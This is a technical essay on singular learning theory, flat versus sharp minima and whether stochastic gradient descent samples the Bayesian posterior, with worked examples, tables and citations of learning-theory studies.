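Measured on the small training set, the network trained on 60 digits lay in a much larger region than the one trained on 60,000, yet it classified only 67.5 per cent of new digits correctly, compared with 97.7 per cent for the other network. The same happened on CIFAR-10. Volume estimates in so many dimensions are unreliable because the longest direction dominates them, but the average and shortest distances gave the same ordering, so the result doesn't depend on a few unusually long directions.

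Fan and colleagues found that, among networks trained on the same data, those with larger regions usually generalised better, whether the difference in size came from the batch size or from SAM. When they added wrongly labelled examples to the training set, the resulting networks still fitted the original data but generalised poorly, and their regions were smaller. They explain these results by proposing that most sharp solutions generalise badly but a few are excellent, and that training rarely finds the excellent ones without more data to eliminate the wide alternatives. The isolated teacher of the binary perceptron is an extreme example of an excellent sharp solution.

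The rule can fail even when the comparison is restricted to one training set. Fan and colleagues trained a network on arithmetic modulo 97, a task on which test accuracy can stay low long after the network has fitted its training examples and then rise sharply. Between 500 and 5,000 passes through the same data, the training loss barely changed and test accuracy rose substantially, while the region around the solution steadily shrank.

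The calculation for the continuous committee machine shows that the relation between flatness and generalisation can also depend on the task and on how flatness is measured. With real-valued labels, both the average and the largest curvature fell as more data improved generalisation. With labels of +1 or −1, they fell reliably only when the network had many more weights than patterns, and otherwise the relation could reverse. The committee machine's units lack the scaling symmetry of ReLUs, so rescaling can't explain the reversal.

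The two studies' results conflict even for classifiers with many more weights than patterns. In the committee machine, solutions became flatter as the training set grew. In Fan and colleagues' image classifiers, the distance one could move from a solution before reaching a fixed loss shrank as a power of the number of examples. For the fully connected network on MNIST, a thousand times more data reduced this distance to about 28 per cent of its original value. The committee-machine study instead measured curvature at the minimum, and a region can be flat at its centre and still have a nearby edge.

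## What posterior asymptotics claims, and in which limit

Singular learning theory describes how the Bayesian posterior of a fixed network changes as the amount of data grows. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it because classical statistics assumes that different weights always give different models, which is false for neural networks. Its central theorem is about the free energy, a number that measures how well the whole model, including the prior, predicted the data.

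### The free-energy expansion

Let $p(x \mid w)$ be the probability that a network with weights $w$ assigns to an example $x$, and let $\varphi(w)$ be the prior density of the weights. For $n$ independent examples $X_1, \dots, X_n$, the free energy is

$$F_n = -\log \int \prod_{i=1}^n p(X_i \mid w)\,\varphi(w)\,dw .$$

The integral also normalises the posterior, so the share of it that comes from some region of weight space is the posterior probability of that region. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, gives the expansion for large $n$:

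$$F_n = nL_n(w_0) + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O_p(1).$$

Here $L_n(w)$ is the average of $-\log p(X_i \mid w)$ over the examples, and $w_0$ is a parameter setting with the lowest loss on the true data distribution. The first term is therefore the best network's total loss on the examples. $O_p(1)$ is a random remainder whose typical size does not grow with $n$. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ and its multiplicity $m$ come from a volume.

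Let $K(w)$ be the excess loss of $w$ over $w_0$, averaged over the true distribution, and let $v(\varepsilon)$ be the prior volume of the weights with $K(w) \le \varepsilon$. As the tolerance $\varepsilon$ goes to zero,

$$v(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac1\varepsilon\right)^{m-1}$$

for some constant $c$. Small examples, two of which come from Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, show how this works when every weight lies between −1 and 1:

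| Excess loss | Length or area within tolerance $\varepsilon$ | $\lambda$ | $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 | 1 |
| $w^4$ | $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 1/4 | 1 |
| $a^2+b^2$ | $\pi\varepsilon$ | 1 | 1 |
| $a^2b^2$ | $2\varepsilon^{1/2}\,(2+\log\frac1\varepsilon)$ | 1/2 | 2 |

In the last row, the best settings form two crossing lines instead of a point. At a tolerance of 0.0001, about 5.6 per cent of the square is near-optimal, compared with 0.008 per cent for the round bowl $a^2+b^2$.

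The volume formula explains the expansion. Relative to the best network, $n$ examples multiply the probability of a weight setting $w$ by roughly $e^{-nK(w)}$, so the posterior is concentrated mainly on weights with excess loss $K(w)$ below about $1/n$. These weights have prior volume $v(1/n) \approx c\,n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$. The negative logarithm of this volume is $\lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n - \log c$, where the constant $-\log c$ is part of the remainder.

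A model with $d$ weights is regular if different weights always give different models and the loss curves upwards in every direction at its minimum. Then $\lambda = d/2$ and $m = 1$, which gives the classical penalty of $\frac{1}{2}\log n$ per parameter. In a singular model, $\lambda$ can be much smaller.

The coefficient measures complexity relative to how the model is parameterised. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a single weight that mixes two functions, $w^8f_1 + (1-w^8)f_2$. The coefficient is 1/2 if the true function is $f_1$ and 1/16 if it is $f_2$. The model is therefore biased towards $f_2$, even if $f_1$ is the identity function and $f_2$ a random lookup table.

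### Choosing between minima

Suppose a network has two minima with equal loss, one where the excess loss is $w^2$ and one where it is $w^4$. Replacing the random loss by its average, the posterior masses of the two regions are proportional to

$$\int e^{-nw^2}dw = 1.77\,n^{-1/2} \quad\text{and}\quad \int e^{-nw^4}dw \approx 1.81\,n^{-1/4}.$$

The ratio of the flatter minimum's mass to the other's grows like $n^{1/4}$. It is about 10 at $n = 10{,}000$ examples and about 100 at 100 million. On real data, the ratio also includes a random factor, but the typical size of that factor doesn't grow with $n$.

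This holds only if both minima give the same predictions. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, studied minima with equal expected loss but different predictions, and found an extra term of order $\sqrt n$ in the free energy. The average losses of two such minima on a dataset of $n$ examples differ by order $1/\sqrt n$, so their total losses differ by order $\sqrt n$. If the difference between the two losses on one example has a standard deviation of 0.1, then 10,000 examples typically favour one minimum by a factor of about $e^{10}$, or 22,000. Random variation in the sample then matters far more than a tenfold difference in volume.

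*Patterning* (2026) describes the learning coefficient as determining which algorithm the posterior favours among solutions with equal loss. The expansion supports this only if the algorithms behave the same on inputs from the data distribution, though they may differ on inputs the distribution never produces.

When the losses differ, the posterior reflects a tradeoff between accuracy and volume. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) lists losses and coefficients for a small network that compresses six numbers into two and reconstructs them. An arrangement that represents five of the numbers has a loss of 0.06874 and a coefficient of 7, while one that represents all six has a loss of 0.04819 and a coefficient of 8.5. If we treat these as log losses and ignore constants, the posterior favors the second arrangement when $0.02055\,n > 1.5\ln n$,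 which happens above about 445 examples.

The theory also predicts generalisation. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) notes that the error in Bayesian learning is $\lambda/n$ to leading order, where error means the excess log loss of predictions averaged over the posterior. The formula doesn't give the error of a single posterior sample or of a network trained by SGD. Levine calls it a "central open question" whether the same geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

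### Fixed network or growing network

Watanabe's expansion keeps the network fixed and lets the number of examples $n$ grow. The perceptron results let the number of patterns and the number of weights grow together. For a binary perceptron with a teacher, one can write out the free energy and see what each limit captures. With noise-free labels and a uniform prior, the integral in the free energy is simply the fraction of the $2^N$ settings that are solutions. If there are $Z$ solutions,

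$$F_n = N\log 2 - \log Z .$$

If $N$ stays fixed while the data accumulate, eventually only the teacher remains. Then $Z = 1$, and the free energy stays at $N\log2$ however many examples follow. It has no $\log n$ term, so $\lambda = 0$. The volume definition gives the same answer because, with a finite set of weights, the volume stops shrinking once the tolerance is small enough to exclude all but the best settings.

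With a thousand weights and 2,000 patterns, the expected number of solutions besides the teacher is about $2\times10^{-15}$. The exponentially many isolated solutions exist only at lower densities, below about 1.245 patterns per weight in large networks. Strong freezing describes the posterior before the data have ruled out every solution but the teacher, and the fixed-model limit describes it afterwards, so the two results are consistent. $N\log2$ and $\log Z$ are both proportional to $N$ in the proportional limit, but both belong to the bounded remainder in the fixed-model limit. The perceptron calculations are therefore about the part of the free energy that the expansion leaves unspecified.

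When labels are assigned by coin toss, adding patterns to a perceptron of fixed size eventually leaves no weights that classify them all correctly. A posterior that gives zero probability to weights that make any error then no longer exists.

The binary perceptron also fails the conditions of Watanabe's theorem, which covers weights in a region of $d$-dimensional space and log-probabilities that vary analytically with them. Making the weights continuous isn't enough, because without noise a misclassified example still has probability zero. A student at angle $\theta$ from the teacher fits $n$ labels with probability $(1-\theta/\pi)^n$, so the plausible angles shrink like $1/n$, rather than $1/\sqrt n$ as in a regular model. With $d$ free directions, the average volume of weights that fit all the labels falls like $n^{-d}$, so the penalty is about $d\log n$, twice that of a regular model.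 A smooth likelihood such as the logistic one avoids this problem.

Another condition limits how much the log-loss can fluctuate relative to its average. It holds if some setting of the network reproduces the true distribution exactly. Lau and colleagues note that it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data.

### Where the number of solutions goes

A practical network has a finite number of weights and a finite number of examples, and either limit may be a poor guide to it. An invented model shows what can go wrong with the fixed-model limit. Let the network have $N$ continuous weights and two kinds of minima that compute the same function:

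- $e^{sN}$ separate regular minima, each with $\lambda = N/2$;
- one degenerate region with $\lambda = N/4$.

If all other constants are ignored, each has posterior mass $n^{-\lambda}$. The regular minima together then outweigh the degenerate region by

$$\frac{e^{sN}\,n^{-N/2}}{n^{-N/4}} = \exp\Big\{N\Big[s - \frac{\ln n}{4}\Big]\Big\}.$$

The degenerate region wins only when $n$ exceeds $e^{4s}$. For $s = 3$ this is about 163,000, and with 100 weights the ratio behaves as follows:

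| Examples | Mass of regular minima relative to the degenerate region |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | $2\times10^{30}$ |
| 100,000 | $2\times10^{5}$ |
| 163,000 | about 1 |
| 1,000,000 | $2\times10^{-20}$ |

(Below about 400 examples the model makes no sense, because the regular minima would need more than the whole prior volume.)

For any fixed $N$, the expansion correctly predicts that the posterior eventually concentrates on the degenerate region as $n$ grows. With 100,000 examples, however, a posterior sample almost certainly comes from one of the regular minima. Their free energy is $(N/2)\ln n - sN$ above that of the best network, and since $sN$ doesn't depend on $n$, the fixed-model expansion includes it in the constant term. The number of solutions can therefore grow exponentially with $N$ without affecting $\lambda$.

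Ignoring the other constants was also a strong assumption, because they too can grow with $N$. In a regular model with smooth likelihood, the mass of one minimum is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{2\pi}{n}\right)^{N/2}\frac{1}{\sqrt{\det I}},$$

where the matrix $I$ holds the curvature of the loss. With a million weights and 100,000 examples, the leading term $(N/2)\ln n$ is about 5.8 million, and the "constant" $(N/2)\ln 2\pi$ is already 0.9 million. The curvature can matter even more. In a perceptron-like network each weight contributes only a share of about $1/\sqrt N$ to the sum, so its curvature is of order $1/N$. If every direction has curvature $1/N$, the determinant changes the free energy by $-(N/2)\ln N$, or about −6.9 million, which is larger in size than the leading term.

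This replaces $n$ with $n/N$. If the same scaling applies to both kinds of minima in the invented model, the degenerate region dominates only above about 163,000 examples per weight, or $1.6\times10^{11}$ examples for a million weights. In the proportional limit $n/N$ stays fixed, so adding weights and examples together does not bring the network closer to this threshold. The number of solutions and the volume each occupies then matter equally.

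The invented model gives no information about the value of $s$ in a real network. Degenerate regions may dominate much earlier if $s$ is small or if there are many such regions.

### Local entropy and the local learning coefficient

Lau and colleagues defined a local version of the learning coefficient, which applies to one minimum $w^*$ instead of the whole weight space. They take a ball around $w^*$ in which no point has a lower average loss than $w^*$. As the tolerance goes to zero, the volume of near-optimal weights inside the ball shrinks roughly as a power of the tolerance, and the exponent is the local learning coefficient $\lambda(w^*)$. For example, if a network has ten weights and the excess loss near the minimum is a sum of eight squares, the loss is constant along two directions and the coefficient is 4.

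Local entropy sounds similar, since it also measures how much room there is around a solution. But it counts the solutions at some finite distance, or measures their volume, whereas the learning coefficient is a rate that describes what happens at ever smaller tolerances. The two can rank minima in opposite orders. Compare a wide quadratic minimum, where the excess loss is $w^2/100$, with a narrow quartic one, where it is $10{,}000\,w^4$:

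| Tolerance | How far $w$ can move, quadratic | How far $w$ can move, quartic |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| $10^{-8}$ | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| $10^{-12}$ | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |

The quartic minimum has the lower coefficient, 1/4 compared with 1/2. But the quadratic minimum has more volume at any tolerance above $10^{-8}$, and more of the posterior mass lies near it until $n$ reaches roughly 100 million.

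Local entropy also concerns weights that fit the training set, while the local learning coefficient concerns the average loss over the true distribution. In the continuous perceptron with a teacher, this average loss falls steadily as the student turns towards the teacher, so the teacher is the only minimum. A student that fits all its training patterns but misclassifies 20 per cent of new ones may have a high local entropy, but it has no local learning coefficient because it is not at a minimum of the average loss. In practice, Lau and colleagues used the minimum that training finds as a stand-in and saw no ill effects in their experiments.

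Changes of coordinates also affect the two measures differently. Lau and colleagues proved that a smooth, invertible change of variables leaves the local learning coefficient unchanged. In the ReLU example with $vw = 1$, the coefficient is therefore 1/2 at every solution, although the strip of good weights is seven times wider around some solutions than around others. Volume at a fixed tolerance and local entropy both depend on the coordinates. Because of its invariance, the coefficient does not reflect constant-factor differences in width, but these can determine where the posterior concentrates at a given $n$.

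Despite these differences, both measures can come from the same integral. To estimate the learning coefficient, Lau and colleagues start from the quantity that Entropy-SGD minimises, but centre it on $w^*$ and replace $L$ with the total training loss, $nL_n$. At a finite $n$, this quantity directly measures the volume of low-loss weights around $w^*$, while the learning coefficient describes only how the quantity grows with $\log n$.

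### Finite data and many dimensions

Dmitry Vaintrob, who has measured learning coefficients in trained networks, argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that the fixed-model limit is the wrong one for deep learning. He accepts both the theorem and Bayesian learning as a model of training, but objects that real networks have so many weights that the limit may describe them only at absurdly large $n$. In the worst case, the number of examples needed to guarantee the prediction is exponential in some power of the number of weights.

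He also points out that the theorem needs exact singularities. A slight change to the loss can remove one, as with

$$K(w) = w^4 + 0.001\,w^2 .$$

The quadratic term dominates near zero, so the true coefficient is 1/2. But it is the larger term only when $w^2 < 0.001$, where the excess loss is below two millionths. With far fewer than 500,000 examples, the posterior behaves as if the coefficient were 1/4. An almost-singular network can therefore look singular at every realistic dataset size, even though its coefficient under the theorem is correctly that of a regular model. Vaintrob expects this to be common, since any of rounding, noise or an imperfect match between architecture and task would be enough to remove an exact singularity.

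In the first of his two examples, a network learns addition modulo a prime. A theory of wide networks treats each neuron's weights as a random draw from one fixed distribution, and he reports that experiments confirm the theory's predictions. Under this theory, the leading term of the free energy is a fixed amount per neuron and doesn't come from the neighborhood of any singularity. That amount also depends on a numerical integral, whereas a learning coefficient is always rational.

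The second example approximates a matrix by a product of two others. The free energy depends on the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts in different directions. The theory's singular prediction applies if some of these values are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. Vaintrob says that in trained networks most of them fall off roughly like $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between about 0.3 and 0.5. At $\alpha = 0.4$, the thousandth value is 6.3 per cent of the first and the two-thousandth is 4.8 per cent, so there is no natural place to start treating values as zero. He reports that the singular prediction then gets even the growth rate of the free energy wrong, but he leaves out much of the calculation.

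Experiments by Lau and colleagues suggest that having many weights need not be a problem in itself. They estimated the coefficient for deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in a row, because its exact value is known for these models. The estimates were accurate for networks of up to 100 million weights trained on a million examples. A million examples is far from an exponential number, but the test was favourable in two ways. Where the true matrices had reduced rank, the singularity was exact by construction. The number of examples was also far more than needed, since about 3,000 noise-free examples are enough to determine a linear map with at most 3,000 inputs. The experiment tested only the coefficient, not the constants, which determined where the posterior concentrated in the invented model.

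The estimator itself works at a finite scale. It samples weights near $w^*$ from a softened posterior and measures how much the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\ln n}\big(\text{average loss of the samples} - \text{loss at } w^*\big).$$

An estimate of 1,000 from 50,000 examples means that the loss rose by about 0.22. The estimate describes a real property of the region around the network, but it may differ from an estimate made at a rise of one millionth. Vaintrob values such measurements and proposes calling the measured quantity a heat capacity, the physicists' term for how energy responds to temperature, because that term is meaningful whether or not the network is near a singularity.

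Daniel Murfet, who worked with Lau on the local coefficient, concedes part of the point in the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. He says that the formula holds as $n$ grows, but that the lower-order terms are unknown and could in principle prevent the predicted behaviour from appearing in real systems. He considers this an empirical question and finds the evidence from small language models encouraging.

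### A posterior around the trained network

The perceptron argument concerns where the whole posterior puts its mass, so one reply is to restrict the prior to a ball $B$ around the trained weights $w^*$ and consider only the posterior inside it. Lau and colleagues showed that the free energy of this local posterior has the same expansion as that of the full one, with $w^*$ in place of $w_0$ and the local coefficient and multiplicity in place of the global ones.

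The result requires that $w^*$ minimize the average loss within the ball, that no equally good setting in the ball be more degenerate, and that the usual condition on fluctuations hold there. It doesn't depend on how many solutions lie outside the ball, how training arrived at $w^*$, or how rare such weights are under the flat measure. In the invented model, a ball that contains only the degenerate region has the coefficient $N/4$ at every $n$, even when nearly all of the full posterior is elsewhere.

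This is a good defence of the local learning coefficient as a measurement. But it gives up the prediction that made the theory interesting as an account of training, that networks end up in certain regions because the posterior favours them. The theory now only describes the region SGD reached. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that the coefficient's role in favouring some solutions over others has been "only rigorously established for Bayesian learning," though they suspect that it extends to SGD. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) also lists the restriction to the Bayesian setting as a limitation of the theory.

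The local posterior doesn't fully describe the trained network either. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume is near its surface. With a million binary weights, about $10^{200}$ times as many settings lie exactly 10,000 flips from $w^*$ as lie 9,900 flips away. If $w^*$ is a perceptron solution with a large margin, few enough of these settings misclassify a pattern that almost all solutions in the ball are also near its edge, and they typically have smaller margins than $w^*$. A sample from the local posterior can therefore differ systematically from the network at the centre. Predicting where in the region SGD tends to stay requires a separate model of its movement. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) proposes one that adjusts the posterior for how easily training can reach each setting.

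Restricting the region to a ball does not answer Vaintrob's objection either. The ball has as many dimensions as the full weight space, so the constants inside it can still grow with the number of weights, and a singularity at its centre may still be only approximate.

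## Whether trained networks look like posterior samples

The argument against posterior asymptotics also depends on its last premise, that SGD relates to its posterior in the same way that the perceptron algorithms relate to the flat measure. If that were true, SGD would regularly return networks that a random draw from the posterior would almost never produce. But SGD on ordinary networks differs from the perceptron algorithms in the weights, the data, the number of spare parameters and the source of randomness.

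The comparison is weaker for continuous weights because solutions with a positive margin cannot be isolated, which leaves at most a contrast between narrow and wide solutions. In the continuous committee machine, gradient descent even ended at minimisers that looked typical.

Structured data also weaken the case for isolated solutions, because of the inputs more than the labels. The perceptron with a teacher still freezes, even though its labels follow a rule. But suppose a binary perceptron classifies images in which 50 border pixels are zero in every training example. The weights on those pixels don't affect the weighted sum for any training example, so flipping them one at a time connects every solution to at least $2^{50}-1$ others. Gong and Li's theorem doesn't apply here, since it requires every input to vary equally.

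Surplus weights have opposing effects on how closely trained networks resemble posterior samples. In a binary network, they create dense regions of solutions, but typical solutions stay isolated. In a continuous network, a large enough surplus connects all the solutions. But a surplus also means that the data determine less of the function, so SGD and the posterior can differ more.

The source of randomness matters too. Reinforced message passing starts from averages over solutions, and SBPI has a special rule for barely correct patterns. SGD has neither, although the cross-entropy loss also rewards larger margins. SGD's noise comes from the random choice of examples, and under ideal conditions such noise makes training sample from the posterior. Experiments are needed to determine how far real training departs from those conditions.

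### Comparing functions instead of weights

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*, used SGD to train networks many times on the same data and treated the list of labels that a network gave to a set of test inputs as its function. They compared how often SGD produced each function with that function's posterior probability. They approximated the posterior using a Gaussian process, which is the limit of an infinitely wide network. SGD's frequencies and the approximate posterior probabilities were strongly correlated. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that this approximation requires infinite width and so doesn't apply to practical networks.

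In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) sampled the posterior of finite networks directly using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which moves the weights along simulated physical trajectories. They ran it for far longer than would be practical in ordinary training. Averaging the samples' predictions gave higher accuracy than a single network trained by SGD. This supports Bayesian prediction but provides little evidence about the last premise, which compares one trained network with one posterior sample. In the perceptron, SBPI's solutions are worse than the posterior average but better than a single sample.

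Even if SGD and the posterior gave every function the same probability, they could still disagree about the weights. In the earlier ReLU example, $v\max(0,wx)$, every positive pair with $vw=1$ computes the same function. Let $r$ be the error on the current example, with $x$ positive. One step of size $\eta$ on the squared loss subtracts $\eta r w x$ from $v$ and $\eta r v x$ from $w$, and therefore

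$$v_{\text{new}}^2 - w_{\text{new}}^2 = (v^2-w^2)\,(1-\eta^2r^2x^2).$$

When the steps are small, every error brings the two weights closer to equality. With $x=1$, a step size of 0.1 and noisy labels that cause errors of about 0.1, the difference between the squared weights shrinks by one part in 10,000 per step. A network that starts at $v=2$ and $w=0.5$ ends close to $v=w=1$ after 50,000 steps, while its function hardly changes. By contrast, a posterior with a uniform prior is spread along the whole curve.

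*Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves that gradient noise causes such a systematic drift for a broad class of continuous symmetries. *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) describes a related effect, where noise draws SGD towards simpler subnetworks, such as those with sparse or low-rank weights. A posterior with a continuous density gives zero probability to any lower-dimensional set, though it may concentrate near one.

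A difference between the weights SGD finds and those the posterior favors doesn't always matter for posterior asymptotics. In the ReLU example, the local learning coefficient is 1/2 everywhere on the curve, so the theory gives the right coefficient for SGD's solution even though the posterior mispredicts where on the curve that solution lies.

### Drawing weights until they fit

A simpler test is to train a network without gradients, by repeatedly drawing all the weights at random until the network classifies every training example correctly. Researchers call this "guess and check". Each accepted network is an exact sample from the prior restricted to solutions, so it is the continuous counterpart of a draw from the flat measure.

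Chiang and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* to support the volume hypothesis, which holds that solutions generalising well occupy more of weight space than those that don't. Among networks with similar normalised loss, those drawn at random had similar test accuracy to those trained with SGD. They concluded that the architecture accounts for most of a network's ability to generalise and that SGD's bias is secondary.

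Peleg and Hein traced much of this similarity to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which makes a network's outputs so large that the loss is tiny as soon as the labels are right. SGD then practically stops, leaving small margins. Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 2,000 copies of LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained to tell the digits 0 and 7 apart from 16 examples:

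| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random draws | 82.8% |
| SGD, weights start between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD, standard smaller starting weights | 96.3% |

Rescaling a layer's weights does not change how a ReLU network classifies, so the scale of the prior has no effect on random draws, but it had a large effect on SGD. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by random drawing. These networks already fitted the data, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost all cases and gave results similar to those of ordinary training. This is probably because cross-entropy loss decreases as margins grow, so SGD doesn't stop at a random solution.

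Widening the networks improved SGD's results but barely changed those of random draws. Adding depth worsened the results of random draws and either worsened SGD's or made no difference to them. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture, at least for training sets this small.

The small training sets are a serious limitation. Guessing 16 two-way labels at random succeeds once in 65,536 attempts, and guessing 32 succeeds once in about 4 billion. For 30 images in ten classes, the chance is $10^{-30}$. Peleg and Hein could therefore use at most 32 examples and only two classes. Many different functions fit so little data, so a preference for large margins could matter more than it might with thousands of examples.

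Random draws also sample a different posterior from the one that corresponds to SGD's loss. They treat all solutions alike, whereas a cross-entropy likelihood gives more probability to confident ones. With 16 two-way labels, the likelihood can favour one solution over another by a factor of at most 65,536, because each correctly classified example has a likelihood between 1/2 and 1. With 600 labels in ten classes, the limit is $10^{600}$. A difference between SGD and random draws therefore doesn't by itself show that SGD differs from the posterior for its own loss.

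Theoretical results for width and depth are different. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved for a simple model that random draws generalise worse as the network gets wider and better as it gets deeper. They also proved that gradient descent can outperform random draws in wide networks. So neither the width effect nor the depth effect seems to hold for neural networks in general.

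### Counting the solutions of larger networks

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, found a way to study typical solutions without waiting for a lucky draw. They used networks with binary weights and estimated how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. Their method, the Wang–Landau algorithm, works as follows:

1. It starts with the same estimated count for every combination of accuracies.
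2. It proposes flipping a few weights and always accepts if the new combination has a lower estimated count. Otherwise, it accepts with a probability equal to the old count divided by the new one.
3. After each proposal, it raises the estimated count for the current combination, which discourages the search from returning there.
4. When the search has visited all combinations about equally often, it repeats the process with smaller increases.

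Rare combinations have low counts, so the search reaches settings that a random draw would almost never find. Pakman and colleagues ran several searches in parallel over overlapping ranges of accuracy. The longest took 645 hours, almost four weeks.

They studied three convolutional networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, using MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. Among settings with no training errors, the number of solutions fell off so quickly around its peak that a random solution would almost certainly have close to the peak test accuracy. They compared this with BinaryConnect, which trains hidden continuous variables and uses their signs as weights. The following errors are for the smallest network, with gradients computed on the whole training set:

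| Data | Training images | Typical solution | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 71.5% | 41.3% | 30.2 | 1.73 |
| MNIST | 300 | 33.4% | 16.8% | 16.6 | 1.99 |
| MNIST | 600 | 25.0% | 11.5% | 13.5 | 2.17 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 68.3% | 41.2% | 27.1 | 1.66 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 37.9% | 23.5% | 14.4 | 1.61 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 32.7% | 23.6% | 9.1 | 1.39 |

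Pakman and colleagues emphasise that the gap generally narrows as the training set grows. They suggest that this reconciles Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and colleagues (2026), who studied larger training sets. *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability*, the paper by Yang and colleagues, used molecular dynamics, a method for simulating the motion of atoms, to estimate how much of weight space has each level of loss and accuracy. According to Pakman and colleagues, the most common low-loss networks in many of these models generalised at least as well as networks trained with carefully tuned SGD. In one case, the effect disappeared when the network was wide enough.

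The narrowing gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because a gap in percentage points can shrink as errors fall even if one method keeps making twice as many errors as the other. Between 30 and 600 images, the ratio of a typical solution's error to that of full-batch gradient descent rose for all three networks on MNIST and fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. Most of the narrowing also took place between 30 and 300 images, and some gaps widened from 300 to 600.

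The two studies differ in the type of weights as well as the amount of data. Molecular dynamics moves continuous weights, whereas Pakman and colleagues used binary ones. Their experiment varies the amount of data but keeps the weights binary, so it can't separate the two explanations. If continuous weights bring typical and learned solutions closer together, as in the committee machine, that would also help explain why Yang and colleagues found little or no advantage for SGD.

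But the comparison with the perceptron holds up well for binary networks. Gradient training beat the typical solution in every case, by at least 5.4 percentage points even with 600 images. BinaryConnect's hidden variables also resemble the hidden integers of SBPI, so this version of gradient descent is closer to the perceptron algorithms than ordinary SGD is.

Gradient noise does not seem to cause this advantage. Pakman and colleagues also trained with small random batches, and full-batch training had the higher average accuracy in 16 of the 18 comparisons. Width helped typical solutions here, though it had hardly affected Peleg and Hein's random draws. Typical solutions of the wider network were more accurate than those of the smallest one in five of six cases, and 0.1 points less accurate in the sixth.

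Measuring the region around a single trained network can't replace such counts. On the spiral task and in modular arithmetic, Fan and colleagues found that networks trained on little data sometimes lay in smaller regions than networks trained on more, unlike with digits. They point out that many small regions can together occupy more volume than a few large ones.

### When gradient noise samples the posterior

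A standard argument that SGD samples from a posterior relies on its similarity to Langevin dynamics, the motion of a particle that rolls downhill while random forces push it around. SGD behaves approximately this way when its steps are small. In the long run, the particle visits each setting of the weights with a frequency given by a Gibbs measure. When the loss is the negative log-posterior, that measure is a tempered posterior, which is the posterior raised to a power that makes it flatter or more sharply peaked.

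*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) lists conditions for this result. SGD must draw batches uniformly, and the batches must be much smaller than the dataset. The gradient noise must act in every direction, and its strength must vary slowly as the weights change. The loss must also pull the weights back when they move too far away.

A single quadratic minimum shows why the requirement on noise is hard to satisfy. Suppose the average loss in some direction is $\frac12hw^2$ and the gradient of one example has variance $c$. With batch size $B$ and a small step size $\eta$, the weight eventually fluctuates with variance $\eta c/(2hB)$. The posterior from $n$ examples has variance $1/(nh)$ if we ignore the prior. If $c$ were the same in every direction, SGD would match the posterior at a single temperature, $n\eta c/(2B)$.

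For models that fit the data well, however, $c$ is usually close to $h$. The noise is then weaker in flatter directions, and SGD's variance becomes $\eta/(2B)$ regardless of the curvature. With 60,000 examples, batches of 100 and a step size of 0.1, the standard deviations are as follows:

| Curvature $h$ | SGD, eventually | Posterior | Steps for SGD to settle, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.022 | 0.004 | 10 |
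| 0.01 | 0.022 | 0.041 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.022 | 0.41 | 100,000 |

SGD therefore spreads out too much in the steep direction and too little in the flat ones, and no single temperature corrects both. In the flattest direction, its position also depends on where it started for about 170 passes through the data.

*What is the Long-Run Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent?* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues) allows for more general noise and shows that the long-run distribution still resembles a Gibbs measure, with the step size as the temperature. But the energy depends on the statistics of the noise as well as on the loss, so the region with the lowest energy doesn't always contain the lowest loss. Huang and Deng note that noise that varies with direction and position need not lead to any equilibrium Gibbs measure.

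In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), Scherlis and Belrose think that training real networks probably does not sample from the posterior. They note that even Langevin training, which deliberately adds the right kind of noise, would take unrealistically long to reach the posterior, and that SGD's distribution is also wrong at small scales. They expect a weaker claim to hold, that the optimiser selects among low-loss weights reasonably fairly relative to the prior.

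### Degenerate minima in toy landscapes

*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* (Corlouer and Macé, 2024) examines the effect of weaker noise in flat directions at degenerate minima, where the loss has no curvature in at least one direction. The study used models with one or two weights, which made it possible to compare many SGD runs with the posterior.

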